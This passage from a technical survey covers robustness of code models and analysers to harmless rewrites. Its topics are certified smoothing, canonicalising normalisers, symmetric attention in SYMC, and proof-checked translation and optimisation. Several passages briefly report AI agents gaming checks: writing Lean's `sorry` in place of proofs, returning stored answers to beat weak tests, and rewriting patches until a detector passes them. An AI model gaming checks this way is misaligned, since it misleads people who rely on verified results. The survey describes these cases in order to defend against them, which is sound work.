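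The number of model calls needed rises steeply near the largest radius that can be certified. With 99.5% of bytes deleted and 95% confidence, certifying a radius of 100 bytes takes 27 unanimous votes, 137 bytes takes 928, and 138 takes over 4,200. No number of votes can certify 139. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes with on the order of 1,000 calls per file. Checking every variant within that radius would take more than 10³⁰⁸ calls.

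*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts the deletion rate to the length of the input. A fixed rate of 90% leaves about 20 words of a 200-word text and 200 words of a 2,000-word text, although 20 words might be enough to classify either. AdaptDel can delete 99% of the longer text, which raises the maximum certified radius from 6 edits to about 68. On four English classification tasks, this increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average. Accuracy was up to two points lower than with earlier certified methods. The mean radius counts wrong answers as zero, so it doesn't have the ambiguity of ENBECOME's figures.

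AdaptDel also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit multiplies the number of variants, however. There are about ten million ways to replace one token in a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, so four or five extra edits can account for the whole increase.

AdaptDel uses 1,000 model calls to predict a label and 4,000 more to certify it. That is feasible for a small classifier, but a coding agent that takes ten minutes per task would need about five weeks of computing time for 5,000 runs. ENBECOME uses only 100 calls, though the paper understates the extra time by calling it "slight". A vote takes about 50 to 70 times as long as a single answer from a model retrained with either of two other methods, and making the copies adds 1.3 seconds per function. Retraining with one of those methods, SPACE, took 2,240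 seconds, so it takes less total time than ENBECOME after about 1,100 functions. But SPACE lowered the average attack success in defect detection only to 27.29%, gives no certificate and requires access to the model's weights.

### Edit distance and program behaviour

A certificate measured in bytes or characters covers every edit within its radius, including edits that change what the program does. Inserting a single `=` turns the faulty `get_byte` into the patched one. If a detector has a certified radius of one character on the faulty version, it must give both versions the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. A detector that correctly classifies both the faulty and patched versions of a program must have a certified radius smaller than the distance between them.

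Smoothing by deletion makes this conflict worse. If each copy of `get_byte` loses 99% of its characters, the extra `=` survives in only 1% of copies, so the vote shares for the two versions can differ by at most one percentage point. The smoothed model can distinguish them only if both votes are almost tied, in which case neither answer has a useful certificate. The film-review and malware results don't carry over to such tasks, because a review or a malicious file often contains many separate clues, while a missing bounds check may depend on one character.

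In the RS-Del paper, Huang and colleagues give the English example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Wang and colleagues certify answers to school mathematics problems against an average of 1.16 changed words. Although they generated their random copies with synonyms, their formal definition allows any word as a replacement, so a radius of one covers a problem in which "three" has become "four".

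For malware, Huang and colleagues accept that their certificates also cover broken or harmless files, because overestimating the attacker only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. This is reasonable when a false alarm about a damaged virus does no harm, but not for a defect detector, whose users need the alarm to stop once they have fixed the bug.

Edit-distance certificates also leave out many equivalent programs. Appending 10,000 unused bytes to an executable usually doesn't change its behaviour, but it takes 10,000 insertions. At the 99.5% deletion rate, RS-Del's median certified radius is 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file, while some published attacks make millions of edits. Of the six attacks that Huang and colleagues tried, four produced files well outside the certified distance. RS-Del still had a lower attack success rate than the ordinary detector for four of the six, but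 the certificate doesn't explain this measured benefit.

A byte-level radius is informative when the relevant rewrite is short. For example, a radius of 128 bytes rules out an attack that evades a detector by overwriting 60 unused bytes in a file header. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches in a widely used set of hand-written malware rules, so edits of this size can defeat conventional detectors. They also offer a version that counts machine instructions instead of bytes. This is closer to how an attacker rewrites code, although changing one instruction can still change what the program does.

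Other certificates measure distance in units that are even harder to relate to a rewrite. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies word substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion by adding a different kind of noise for each. It reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, but its method works partly on the numerical vectors that represent words. The paper maintains that the radii correspond to changes in actual words. *AdaptDel* counters that such certificates typically don't cover edit-distance changes of any size.

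The defense in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo et al., 2026) is meant to protect a detector against engines that rewrite malware without altering its malicious payload. The detector reads 2,381 summary features of a file, such as byte counts and imported libraries, and the certified radius limits changes to those features. One rewrite may change a handful of them or nearly all, so the radius doesn't determine how many rewrites the detector can withstand.

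The smoothing is also too weak for a guarantee based on votes alone. Giri and colleagues divide the features into groups of about 50 and make 50 copies of each file, each keeping 80% of the groups. A change to one group therefore appears in about 80% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. They also add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features, but most changes remain fully visible. Certifying robustness against even one arbitrarily changed group would require a further assumption about the base model.

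Measuring the radius by the number of consistently renamed identifiers avoids most of these problems, because every program within the radius is equivalent to the original as long as the new names don't clash. Even a small radius can include changes a programmer might make, and it doesn't require the detector to ignore a change from `>` to `>=`.

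## Models that are invariant by construction

A smoothed model that hides every local name is exactly invariant to renaming them. All the copies it makes of a program are identical, so it needs only one run and has no radius to compute. Its input is a canonical form, which is a fixed representative shared by all programs in an equivalence class.

The same trick works for any relation with a computable canonical form. Write P ~ P′ for the relation, and let N be a normaliser, a function that maps each program to its canonical form. Then P ~ P′ implies N(P) = N(P′), so for any model M,

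M(N(P)) = M(N(P′)).

The proof doesn't depend on M's size, weights or training. It also covers a language model that samples its answers, because both programs produce the same prompt and therefore the same distribution. Full program equivalence is undecidable, so it has no computable canonical form.

A normaliser can give two related programs different forms, in which case the model may give them different answers. It can also give the faulty and patched versions of `get_byte` the same form, in which case no model that takes its output as input can be right about both.

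### Renaming and reordering

To normalise local names, a tool finds the declaration that each name refers to, numbers the declarations from top to bottom, and replaces every use with its declaration's number. P and P′ both become:

```c
int get_byte(const unsigned char *v1, size_t v2, size_t v3) {
    if (v3 > v2) return -1;
    return v1[v3];
}
```

Consistent renaming changes neither the order of declarations nor which declaration each use refers to, so every renamed version gets the same numbers. The patched function keeps its `>=`, so a model can still distinguish it from the faulty one. The tool must choose placeholders that can't clash with a global name. Names that are illegal in C are safe, because nobody has to compile the normalised text.

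Compilers already do something similar. P and P′ normally compile to identical machine code, so a model that reads only the compiled code is also invariant to this renaming. However, an optimising compiler may remove a vulnerability that the model should find, for example by deleting an out-of-bounds read whose result the program never uses.

Reordering needs a rule for which statements are independent. A cautious rule for simple assignments treats two of them as dependent if one writes a variable that the other reads or writes. The normaliser then builds the output one statement at a time, each time taking the alphabetically first statement that doesn't depend on an earlier statement still to be placed. For example, `y = 4; x = 2; z = x;` becomes `x = 2; y = 4; z = x;`, and so does `x = 2; z = x; y = 4;`. Swapping two independent neighbours changes neither the statements nor their required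 order, so the normaliser has the same choices at every step and produces the same output.

Each of these normalisers is exact for its own relation, but applying both doesn't give a canonical form for renaming and reordering together. Take these two programs:

```
a = 2; b = 4; return a - b;
a = 4; b = 2; return b - a;
```

Exchanging the variable names in the first program and then swapping its first two statements gives the second program. Sorting leaves both unchanged, because `a` already comes before `b`. Numbering then produces `v1 = 2; v2 = 4; return v1 - v2;` for the first and `v1 = 4; v2 = 2; return v2 - v1;` for the second. Numbering before sorting gives the same two results.

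Ignoring the names while sorting fixes this example, because the statement with the 2 then always comes first. But `a = 0` and `b = 0` look the same without their names, so the normaliser would have to compare how the rest of the program uses the two variables. In general, this is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical except for their labels, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Practical normalisers therefore tend to use rules that merge most variants, but not all.

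### What normalisation costs

Normalising names discards whatever the names reveal. The functions that convert dollars to cents and metres to centimetres both become `return v1 * 100;`, so a model that sees only the normalised code cannot name both correctly. Names are in principle unnecessary for a task that depends only on behaviour, but a model trained on ordinary code may still rely on them. GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting what programs compute fell by about 23 points when their variables were renamed. Normalising the input to such a model without retraining it could make it invariant to renaming, but with the lower accuracy on every program, including those it previously saw with their original names.

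Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, measured this drawback for authorship attribution, using the same programs by 204 authors and the same attack with which Quiring and colleagues had cut accuracy to 1%. The attack chains rewrites such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and their normaliser covers 35 of its 42 rewrites. The normaliser scores code by features such as the number of `for` loops, and applies rewrites that lower the score until no rewrite lowers it further. They trained one recurrent network on ordinary code, one on attacked code and one on normalised code.

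| Test programs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Attacked with the 35 rewrites | 21.1% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| Attacked with all 42 rewrites | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% |

The figures are accuracies, and the attacker knew about the normaliser. Normalisation lowered accuracy on unmodified code by nearly 10 points, which is unsurprising because the choice of loop helps identify the author. It added under 12 hours of computing time, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training.

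An exact normaliser would have given every attacked program the same form as its original, so the normalised network would have scored 78.7% in the second row as well. It scored 71.2%, so some attacked programs must have ended up in a different form. A normaliser that only lowers a score can get stuck at different forms for two equivalent programs. In the last row, the attacker also uses seven rewrites outside the normaliser's list, which the proof doesn't cover, and accuracy falls by another 21 points.

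Wang and colleagues also prove that exact normalisation doesn't lower the best achievable accuracy under attack, provided that the attacker can undo every rewrite that the normaliser merges. If a classifier gives different answers for programs with the same normal form, the attacker can always switch to one that it gets wrong, so in the worst case it counts as wrong on all of them. Giving all of these programs the same answer therefore can't lower its accuracy under attack.

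Insertions don't meet that condition. Adding code to an almost empty program can produce either a harmless tool or a virus, so a normaliser that merged all programs connected by insertions would treat those two as the same. For a malware detector that looks at which system functions a program calls, Wang and colleagues therefore normalised only the substitution of one function for an equivalent one, and used adversarial training against added calls. Under attack, the detector's miss rate rose from 5.0% to 5.5%, compared with a rise from 5.8% to 27.9% with adversarial training alone.

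More recently, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDefense*, normalised code at several levels, both in the training set and when the model is in use. They tested three pretrained code models on three tasks against three attacks, and report that the defence stopped 95.33% of attacks on average and took 85.86% less time than adversarial training. Two of the attacks rename variables, and the third inserts dead code and changes the code's structure.

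The 95.33% is a rate measured on these attacks, so it doesn't certify anything about other attacks. An exact normaliser for local names would stop every attack that only renames local variables, except on programs that the model already gets wrong. Tian and colleagues assume that some other check will catch any attack that changes what the code does, and they leave out attacks that insert calls to malicious or non-existent library functions. Their results therefore don't show whether the normalised model detects harmful changes.

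Some newer defences use a trained language model to replace suspicious names with more natural ones. This may preserve more accuracy, since the classifier's input still has meaningful names. But the names in two variants of one program may be replaced differently, so the one-line proof doesn't apply.

### SYMC: symmetry inside the network

*Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMC, a transformer with a modified attention layer that builds invariance to reordering into the network. Its layers treat all permitted orders alike, so the model doesn't need a canonical order.

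The design uses a symmetry group, a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, in which every transformation can be undone and any two can be combined into another in the set. Reorderings qualify, but deleting dead code does not, because the deleted code can't be recovered from the result.

SYMC has two parts. The first, r, turns a program c into a list of vectors, one for each token. This part is equivariant, so if g reorders the statements, the vectors move in the same way: r(g(c)) = g(r(c)). The second part, h, makes the prediction, for example from the average of all the vectors. An average doesn't depend on order, so h(g(e)) = h(e) for any list of vectors e. Together,

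h(r(g(c))) = h(g(r(c))) = h(r(c)).

Pei and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a function that checks `a > 0`, checks `b > 0` and then returns `a * b`. Swapping the two checks swaps their vectors and leaves the average unchanged, so the model predicts `calculate_area` for both versions.

Ordinary attention has too much symmetry for this purpose. It compares every token with every other and, without information about positions, is equivariant to all reorderings. It would treat `x = 1; y = x;` and `y = x; x = 1;` alike. SYMC adds a matrix d that records how the statements depend on each other:

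G(E) = V · softmax(KᵀQ + d).

E holds the input vectors as columns. K, Q and V are the usual keys, queries and values, each a learned transformation of E, and softmax acts on each column of scores. The matrix d comes from a program dependence graph, which has an arrow from one statement to a later one if their order must be preserved. Each entry of d is a path length in this graph, measured from the nearest common ancestor of two statements.

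Suppose for simplicity that each statement is one token, and let the permutation matrix Π reorder the columns. If the reordering leaves d unchanged, so that ΠᵀdΠ = d, then

G(EΠ) = VΠ · softmax(ΠᵀKᵀQΠ + d)
= VΠ · softmax(Πᵀ(KᵀQ + d)Π)
= VΠΠᵀ · softmax(KᵀQ + d) · Π
= G(E)Π.

The last step holds because ΠΠᵀ is the identity matrix. The output vectors therefore move exactly as the input vectors do. Stacking several such layers preserves the property, and the argument holds for any learned weights.

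### Measured violations

To test the models, Pei and colleagues reordered statements in Java methods from the Hadoop project and counted how often the predicted method name changed. These are some of the results:

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYMC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| CodeLlama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
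| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how often current LLMs fail. It does show again that a stable average can hide changed answers. GPT-4's F1 score barely moved while 43% of its predictions changed, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. GGNN, a network that processes programs as graphs, has the lowest rate of changed predictions among the models without a guarantee, but with an F1 score of 1.6 it hardly ever predicted the right name. On a yes-or-no defect detection task, GPT-4 changed 13.5% of its answers and CodeLlama 3.4%. SYMC again changed none, and its F1 score of 68.8 was the highest of the models tested.

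The one exception to the 0% is a naming test in which 0.1% of SYMC's predictions changed because the network stored its numbers with only 16 bits. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. A canonical form avoids this problem because the network receives identical input each time.

SYMC's guarantee covers only reordering. Renaming variables lowered its F1 score for naming from 38.9 to 37.5. Pei and colleagues also tested SYMC with an attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues that renames variables, inserts dead code and unrolls loops. The attack changed 26% of SYMC's predictions, compared with 47% to 51% for three other models. Pei and colleagues generated these variants against a different network, so an attack aimed at SYMC itself could change more of its predictions.

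### Extra edges and missing symmetries

The theorem covers automorphisms of the dependence graph, which rearrange the statements so that every arrow lands on an existing arrow. Ideally, the graph would contain an arrow only where one statement affects another in some run, but computing that graph is impractical. SYMC uses a cautious approximation with extra arrows. Pei and colleagues claim that this loses nothing because a graph with more arrows has at least the symmetries of the original.

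Two statements are enough to refute the claim. Suppose that `p` and `q` point to different locations:

```c
*p = 5;
*q = 6;
```

The ideal graph has two points and no arrow, so swapping the points is an automorphism. SYMC's analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so it adds an arrow from the first to the second. Swapping the points would reverse this arrow, and the graph has no arrow in that direction, so its only automorphism is the trivial one, which moves nothing. Pei and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the cautious analysis may overlook symmetries.

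Some legal reorderings also aren't automorphisms, even in a perfect graph. In the program `x = 5; y = 6; z = x + y;`, the first two statements both have arrows to the third, so swapping them preserves the arrows. If the last statement is `z = x` instead, the swap is still harmless, but the only arrow runs from `x = 5` to `z = x`. The swap would make that arrow start at `y = 6`, so it isn't an automorphism. This second program allows three orderings of its statements, but its only automorphism leaves every statement in place. Read literally, the theorem therefore gives no protection against reordering this program.

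The architecture itself does better than the theorem, because SYMC computes a new graph for each program it reads. After the swap, the program is `y = 6; x = 5; z = x;`, and the arrow still runs from `x = 5` to `z = x`. The new matrix is d′ = ΠᵀdΠ, with the same entries in the new order. Using d′ in place of d for the reordered program, the derivation above still works:

VΠ · softmax(ΠᵀKᵀQΠ + ΠᵀdΠ) = V · softmax(KᵀQ + d) · Π.

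This now requires only that each arrow move with its statements, so d can change. The other inputs also move with their statements, because SYMC numbers tokens separately within each statement and otherwise uses only the number of arrows into and out of that statement.

When the two pointer assignments are swapped, the analysis reverses the arrow between them, drawing it from `*q = 6` to `*p = 5`. The network then receives different information about the two statements and may change its answer, although the programs are equivalent.

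In exact arithmetic, SYMC is provably invariant to any reordering that preserves the order of every two statements that its analysis links. This assumes that the analysis links two statements based only on the statements themselves, as a check for shared variables does. The assumption would fail if the tool linked only the last statement of one block to the first statement of the next, because a swap inside a block could then change which statements are linked. Invariance could also fail for functions longer than SYMC's limit of 512 tokens, because if the tool cuts off the end, a swap could move a statement across the cut.

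The covered reorderings thus depend on the analysis. Unnecessary arrows exclude harmless swaps. If an arrow is missing because the analysis overlooked, for example, that two calls write to the same file, SYMC has to ignore a real change and give the same answer for both orders of the calls. The 0% rate is consistent with the proof, but it can't reveal errors in the arrows if the test variants came from the same analysis.

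Automorphisms are safe only if the graph also has no cycles. In a loop that contains `a = b; b = a;`, each statement uses a value that the other wrote. A graph with arrows in both directions would allow the two statements to be swapped, but the swap changes the result. Starting from `a = 1` and `b = 2`, one pass leaves both variables at 2 in the original order and at 1 after the swap. SYMC's arrows follow the order of the program text, which rules out such cycles.

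Sorting the statements with the same dependence analysis would make any model invariant to the same reorderings, without a special attention layer. The case for SYMC therefore rests on accuracy. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues kept the network and replaced only the matrix d. On a task that predicts which region of memory an instruction uses, SYMC scored 14.5% higher than a version equivariant to all reorderings and 36.4% higher than one with ordinary relative positions. Besides guaranteeing invariance, the dependence graph seems to help the network learn. The largest SYMC models have about 68 million parameters, so these results don't show whether the advantage would persist at the size of current LLMs.

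### Program analysers can change their answers too

Conventional program analysers contain no neural network, and one might expect them to respect harmless rewrites automatically. Many don't. Kincaid and Zhu (2026), in *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis*, observe that many analysis tools give no guarantee of robustness. They describe a pair of loops that differ by a new name and an extra variable:

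```c
i = 1;                        x = 1; y = 0;
while (i < 5) { i++; }        while (x < 5) { x++; y += x; }
```

A standard method called polyhedral analysis looks for linear inequalities that hold throughout a loop. It finds 1 ≤ i ≤ 5 for the loop on the left, but only x ≤ 5 for the one on the right. Both results are true, so the analysis is sound. But if the loop on the right also read `a[x - 1]`, the weaker result couldn't rule out a negative index, and the tool might report a fault that it wouldn't report without `y`. The difference comes from widening, which extrapolates from a sequence of inequalities and depends on how the analysis represents them.

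Kincaid and Zhu call an analysis A robust for a class of relations if any such relation between programs P and P′ also holds between A(P) and A(P′). For example, if P′ is P with `x` renamed to `i`, then the inequalities for P′ should be those for P with the same renaming. The first part of SYMC is equivariant in the same sense, but its output is of a different kind. In Kincaid and Zhu's formalism, programs are the objects of a category, relations between them are arrows, and a robust analysis is a functor, a map that preserves those arrows.

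An arrow may point in only one direction. If P′ is P with some additional true assumptions, robustness means that the result for P′ is at least as precise as the result for P. This suits an analyser better than strict invariance, because a programmer who supplies more information should not get a worse answer.

Their method for building robust analyses has three steps. The analysis first extracts a simplified model of the program from a class too weak to express every algorithm. It then analyses that model, and finally translates the result back into an approximate statement about the program. For the loop with `x` and `y`, the simplified model records how much each variable can change in one pass:

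1. Each pass adds exactly 1 to `x`, so after k passes x = 1 + k.
2. Each pass adds at most 5 to `y`, so after k passes y ≤ 5k.
3. If there has been at least one pass, then x ≤ 5.

Since k can't be negative, `x` lies between 1 and 5, as `i` does. Removing `y` from this summary and renaming `x` gives exactly the summary of the shorter loop. Kincaid and Zhu prove that this happens for every pair of programs related by a linear change of variables. They also prove robustness for a wider class of relations that includes loop unrolling, one of the rewrites for which SYMC has no guarantee. They use Rice's theorem to show that robustness can't extend to every pair of equivalent programs. Their theorems don't cover even some simple variations, such as an inner loop that adds `x` to `y` one unit at a time, although this particular analysis still gives a matching result in that case.

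Users of analysers want this kind of stability as much as users of code models do. Kincaid and Zhu cite a report on Coverity, a commercial bug finder, whose developers avoided SMT solvers, randomisation and time limits so that small edits wouldn't make bug reports appear and disappear. Other researchers describe "butterfly effects", in which a minor edit changes a verifier's result for an unrelated part of the program.

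A robust analysis could also serve as the normaliser for a neural network, because the one-line proof doesn't require N(P) to be a program. A classifier that reads only the analysis results is invariant wherever those results are, provided that equivalent results are always written the same way. Meeting that condition takes some work, since `x < 5` and `x <= 4` are equivalent for integers but are different inputs to a network. The classifier would also lose information about any behaviour that the analysis leaves out. For instance, if the analysis gives only upper and lower limits for `y`, the classifier can't distinguish two loops that compute different values within the same limits.

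## Checking each output instead of the model

Smoothing, canonical forms and symmetric networks all constrain how a model reaches its answer. When a model translates, refactors or optimises code, a checker can instead compare each output with the original program and reject any it can't prove equivalent, so nothing has to be proved about the model itself.

Write G(P) for the program that the model generates from P, and let C be an equivalence checker. The system releases G(P) only if C answers "yes". If C is sound, then

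C(P, G(P)) = yes implies G(P) ≡ P.

This argument does not depend on any property of G. Suppose that a model produces a provable translation of `get_byte` on half of its attempts, but on only a quarter after somebody renames the parameters. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed rises from two to four. The instability adds computing time, but no wrong translation is accepted. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same case in *Prediction* for proofs written by language models. A model may produce nonsense, but the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

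### What the argument assumes

The guarantee requires a sound checker, a correct specification and no way around the check.

Many checks that developers call verification are not sound. *SACTOR* (2025), a system that translates C into Rust, counts a function as verified when the whole program passes its end-to-end tests. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that combines a bounded checker with a language model as judge and has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. Retrying weakens such a check further, as with the coding agent that rewrites a patch until a detector passes it.

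The specification is easy to obtain for translation and optimisation, because the original program defines the required behaviour, but a faithful translation also reproduces the original's bugs. For other tasks, somebody has to write the specification, and a proof won't cover any requirement they leave out.

A language model can also find ways around a check. The proof assistant Lean, which checks formal proofs, lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles with a warning. A pipeline that checked only for successful compilation would accept `sorry` as a proof. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects any proof that contains this placeholder, adds an axiom or alters the theorem. People can bypass the check too, for example by merging a rejected translation to meet a deadline.

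### Translating C into Rust

Rust prevents most of the memory errors that are common in C, so many organisations want to convert old C code. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, present R2C2, a tool that proves such translations correct one at a time. No existing formal semantics describes C and Rust in the same terms, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate language and compares them there:

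1. An agent matches the arguments of the two functions. For `get_byte`, it would pair `buf` and `len` with a single Rust slice, which stores its own length.
2. The tool compiles both versions and generates a proof with one gap, the part specific to this pair of programs.
3. A second agent fills the gap. As with k = 4i in the earlier example of two loops, it has to find a relation between the two programs that every iteration preserves.
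4. The proof assistant Rocq checks the finished proof. If the agent concludes that the programs differ, it has to supply an input instead, and the tool runs both programs on it.

The proof establishes that the Rust code refines the C code, so the Rust code may do anything where the C code has undefined behaviour. The proof could therefore succeed if the Rust version of the faulty `get_byte` stops with an error when `idx` equals `len`.

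Kim and colleagues had a language model translate 519 C programs, averaging 13 lines, into Rust. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct (93.6%), reported a counterexample for 26 and failed on 7. Only 3 of the 26 counterexamples revealed real errors. In one of these, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer, so a string of 2³² + 3 characters appears to have length 3 and the program processes only three characters. The Rust version goes through the whole string and crashes, which few test suites would reveal because they rarely include a four-gigabyte string.

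The other 23 counterexamples came from comparing compiled code. C leaves signed overflow undefined, for instance, but the compiler has already chosen one behaviour before R2C2 checks the program. R2C2 then requires the Rust version to match that behaviour, even though C does not require it. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the translation is wrong.

Runs took an average of 23.3 minutes and cost an average of $2.91, but the slowest took more than five and a half hours. Kim and colleagues also validated a 312-line image-compression library, which took 12.6 and 7.0 hours for its two public functions.

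These proofs depend on Rocq's small core, a formal model of LLVM's language, and hand-written models of 103 built-in and library functions. Kim and colleagues also restricted each program's inputs by hand, for example to positive numbers, and the proofs don't cover other inputs. Users of the final binary also have to trust the compiler.

### Translations that repair the original

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) applies output checking to eBPF programs, small pieces of code that Linux loads into its kernel to filter network traffic or monitor the system. A language model translates each program from C to Rust. The Rust compiler, the kernel's own safety checker and a set of style rules can each reject the result. The tool then runs the compiled C and Rust programs on symbols instead of concrete values, which covers many inputs at once, and uses an SMT solver to check whether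 their return values, stored data or emitted events can differ.

Dasu and colleagues report proofs for 109 of 115 programs. They partly proved three more, and the other three exceeded the tool's limits. Each proved program took 17.7 minutes and cost $3.04 on average.

They also asked ordinary coding agents to translate 51 of the programs and to keep working until they judged the result equivalent. All of the translations compiled, but only 12% to 22% passed the equivalence check, depending on the model. Some failures may be less serious than they sound, since a common one was storing a value in a different kind of kernel memory. Even so, the agents' judgement of equivalence was a poor substitute for the check.

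The proofs cover only executions in which every call to a kernel helper function succeeds, and they treat uninitialised memory as zero. These conditions let the translation repair certain bugs. For example, `bashreadline`, a tool that logs shell commands, filled only part of an 84-byte record but sent all of it. The unfilled part could contain kernel addresses useful to an attacker. The Rust version sets those bytes to zero. Requiring full equivalence would rule out this repair. However, the proofs don't establish what the translation does when a helper call fails.

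Other differences require a decision about which program is wrong. A language model makes the first assessment. If it attributes the difference to the translation, the pipeline tries again. If it attributes the difference to the C code, the pipeline stops and a developer decides. Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in the original programs this way, and the maintainers have fixed eight.

### Faster code with the old code as its specification

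Rejecting a model's output does less harm in optimisation than in translation. If a checker rejects a faster version of a function, the developer can keep the original, whereas a rejected translation leaves the developer without a version in the target language to ship.

An early system, *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), used a language model to rewrite loops to process several numbers at once and checked the results with Alive2, the bounded checker for LLVM code. Alive2 can find subtle errors, such as a rewrite that fails only when two arrays overlap in memory. But according to Ye and colleagues, it accepted only 38.2% of LLM-Vectorizer's test programs.

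Proof assistants can check loops without limiting the number of iterations. Liao and colleagues used a language model with Lean to settle 147 of 148 compiler rewrites, half of them valid and half invalid. They proved all 74 valid ones, including 10 on which Alive2 had timed out, but the loops had to belong to a restricted class. Ye and colleagues also mention AutoGate and Ares, which check rewritten hardware designs with commercial equivalence checkers.

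Ye and colleagues themselves work directly in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. They give an agent a function f and ask for a faster function f′ with a proof that

f(x) = f′(x) for every x.

The agents succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. The median speedup was only about 12%, but some changes were far more ambitious, such as replacing a search that takes exponential time with a table of partial results. An agent can also write a function g that is correct only on inputs with some property A, for example sorted lists. It proves that f(x) = g(x) whenever A(x) holds, and then defines

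h(x) = g(x) if A(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise.

The new function h equals f on every input, and it can be faster on sorted lists if checking A doesn't take too long.

Proofs matter here because an agent that optimises code can score better by exploiting weak tests. If it sees the test inputs, it can write a program that returns stored answers and appears very fast. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs that an optimisation system had accepted. A proof has to cover all inputs, so a program that is correct only on the test inputs would fail it.

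Few real applications are written in Lean, so agents first ported 17 of them from C, C++, Go and Rust. Ye and colleagues checked these ports only with tests, so their proofs cover the step from each Lean port to its faster version but not the step from the original application to the port. The 92 proved rewrites sped up 47 of 51 usage scenarios, by an average of 12% compared with the ports, and 15 of the rewritten functions also ran faster than the originals.

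Refactorings can be checked the same way. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) relies on tools that translate Rust into a purely functional language, where proofs often no longer have to deal with pointers. A refactoring that is proved equivalent still may not be worthwhile, since the new code may be harder to read. Similarly, *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) explains that LLVM's developers may reject a provably correct optimisation if it complicates the compiler without making programs meaningfully faster.

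### Classifier verdicts with evidence

A bare label such as "vulnerable" is hard to check, but a detector can also supply evidence. For the faulty `get_byte`, the evidence could be a four-byte buffer with `len` and `idx` both equal to 4. A tool that monitors memory accesses can run the function on this input and detect the read past the end of the buffer.

A "safe" verdict needs a proof that covers every valid call. The patched function reads the buffer only when `idx >= len` is false, so `idx` is less than `len`, and the position is inside the buffer if `buf` holds at least `len` bytes. The same proof fails for the faulty function, because `idx` can still equal `len` when `idx > len` is false.

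With sound checks, the faulty function can't get a "safe" verdict and the patched one can't get a "vulnerable" verdict, however unstable the detector is. If both functions get a checked verdict, the verdicts are correct and therefore different. Ordinary detectors lack this sensitivity on such pairs. After a renaming, the detector may fail to find the input or the proof, and the system must then return "undecided". Rice's theorem implies that any sound system that always returns a result will return "undecided" for some safe programs.

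The assumption about the buffer is part of the specification. If a caller could pass a 10-byte buffer and give its length as 100 bytes, even the patched function would read outside it. Such invalid inputs often cause false alarms. VERT, an older translation checker, reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct. Kim and colleagues found that none of these counterexamples was genuine and that 65 came from invalid inputs, such as an array paired with an unrelated length.

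A single failing input is much easier to check than a proof. To refute a compiler rewrite in Liao and colleagues' system, the language model only has to propose concrete values. A fixed procedure then turns them into a machine-checked proof that the rewrite is wrong. Finding those values can still be hard, and the one rewrite the system couldn't settle was an invalid one.

Safety proofs written by language models are becoming practical for some properties. Kim and colleagues mention recent work in which a language model proved the memory safety of compiled code from real libraries. Memory safety has a general definition, so a program can generate the specification. But whether a web application should let a guest delete an account depends on that application's access rules, which someone has to write down before anything can be proved about them.

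Summaries and function names have no formal specification. A reader can see that `contains` is a bad name for a sorting routine, but cannot prove that `sort` is the right one. A model could translate its English summary into a formal statement and prove that the code satisfies it, but someone would still have to judge whether the statement matches the English.

Even translation between two formal languages often goes wrong. *ITPEval* (2026) examined 322 mathematical statements that language models had translated from other proof assistants into Lean and that Lean had accepted. An automatic check could prove only 174 of them equivalent to the reference statement. Some of the others may also be equivalent, but the check couldn't prove it. Lean's acceptance shows only that a statement is well formed, so an accepted statement may still be a wrong translation.

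Similarly, a tool can check whether a circuit satisfies a generated hardware assertion, the kind of output that changed under harmless rewrites in an earlier example. But if the model derives the assertion from a faulty circuit, the assertion may describe the fault as correct behavior.

### Certificates for language-model pipelines

A proof-carrying certificate is a proof that accompanies an output, so that the recipient can check a stated property without trusting the producer. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a company preprint, applies this idea to software built around a language model. It provides Lean proofs for the ordinary computations that use the model's output and leaves the model itself unverified.

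To delete a file, for example, an agent has to submit a structured request. A small checker then tests conditions such as whether the file is in a permitted folder, and only the checker can carry out the deletion. In Koomullil's experiment, a system of this kind blocked 67% of the unsafe actions inserted for the test, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The proofs were valid, but the written conditions didn't cover the remaining third of the unsafe actions, so those got through.

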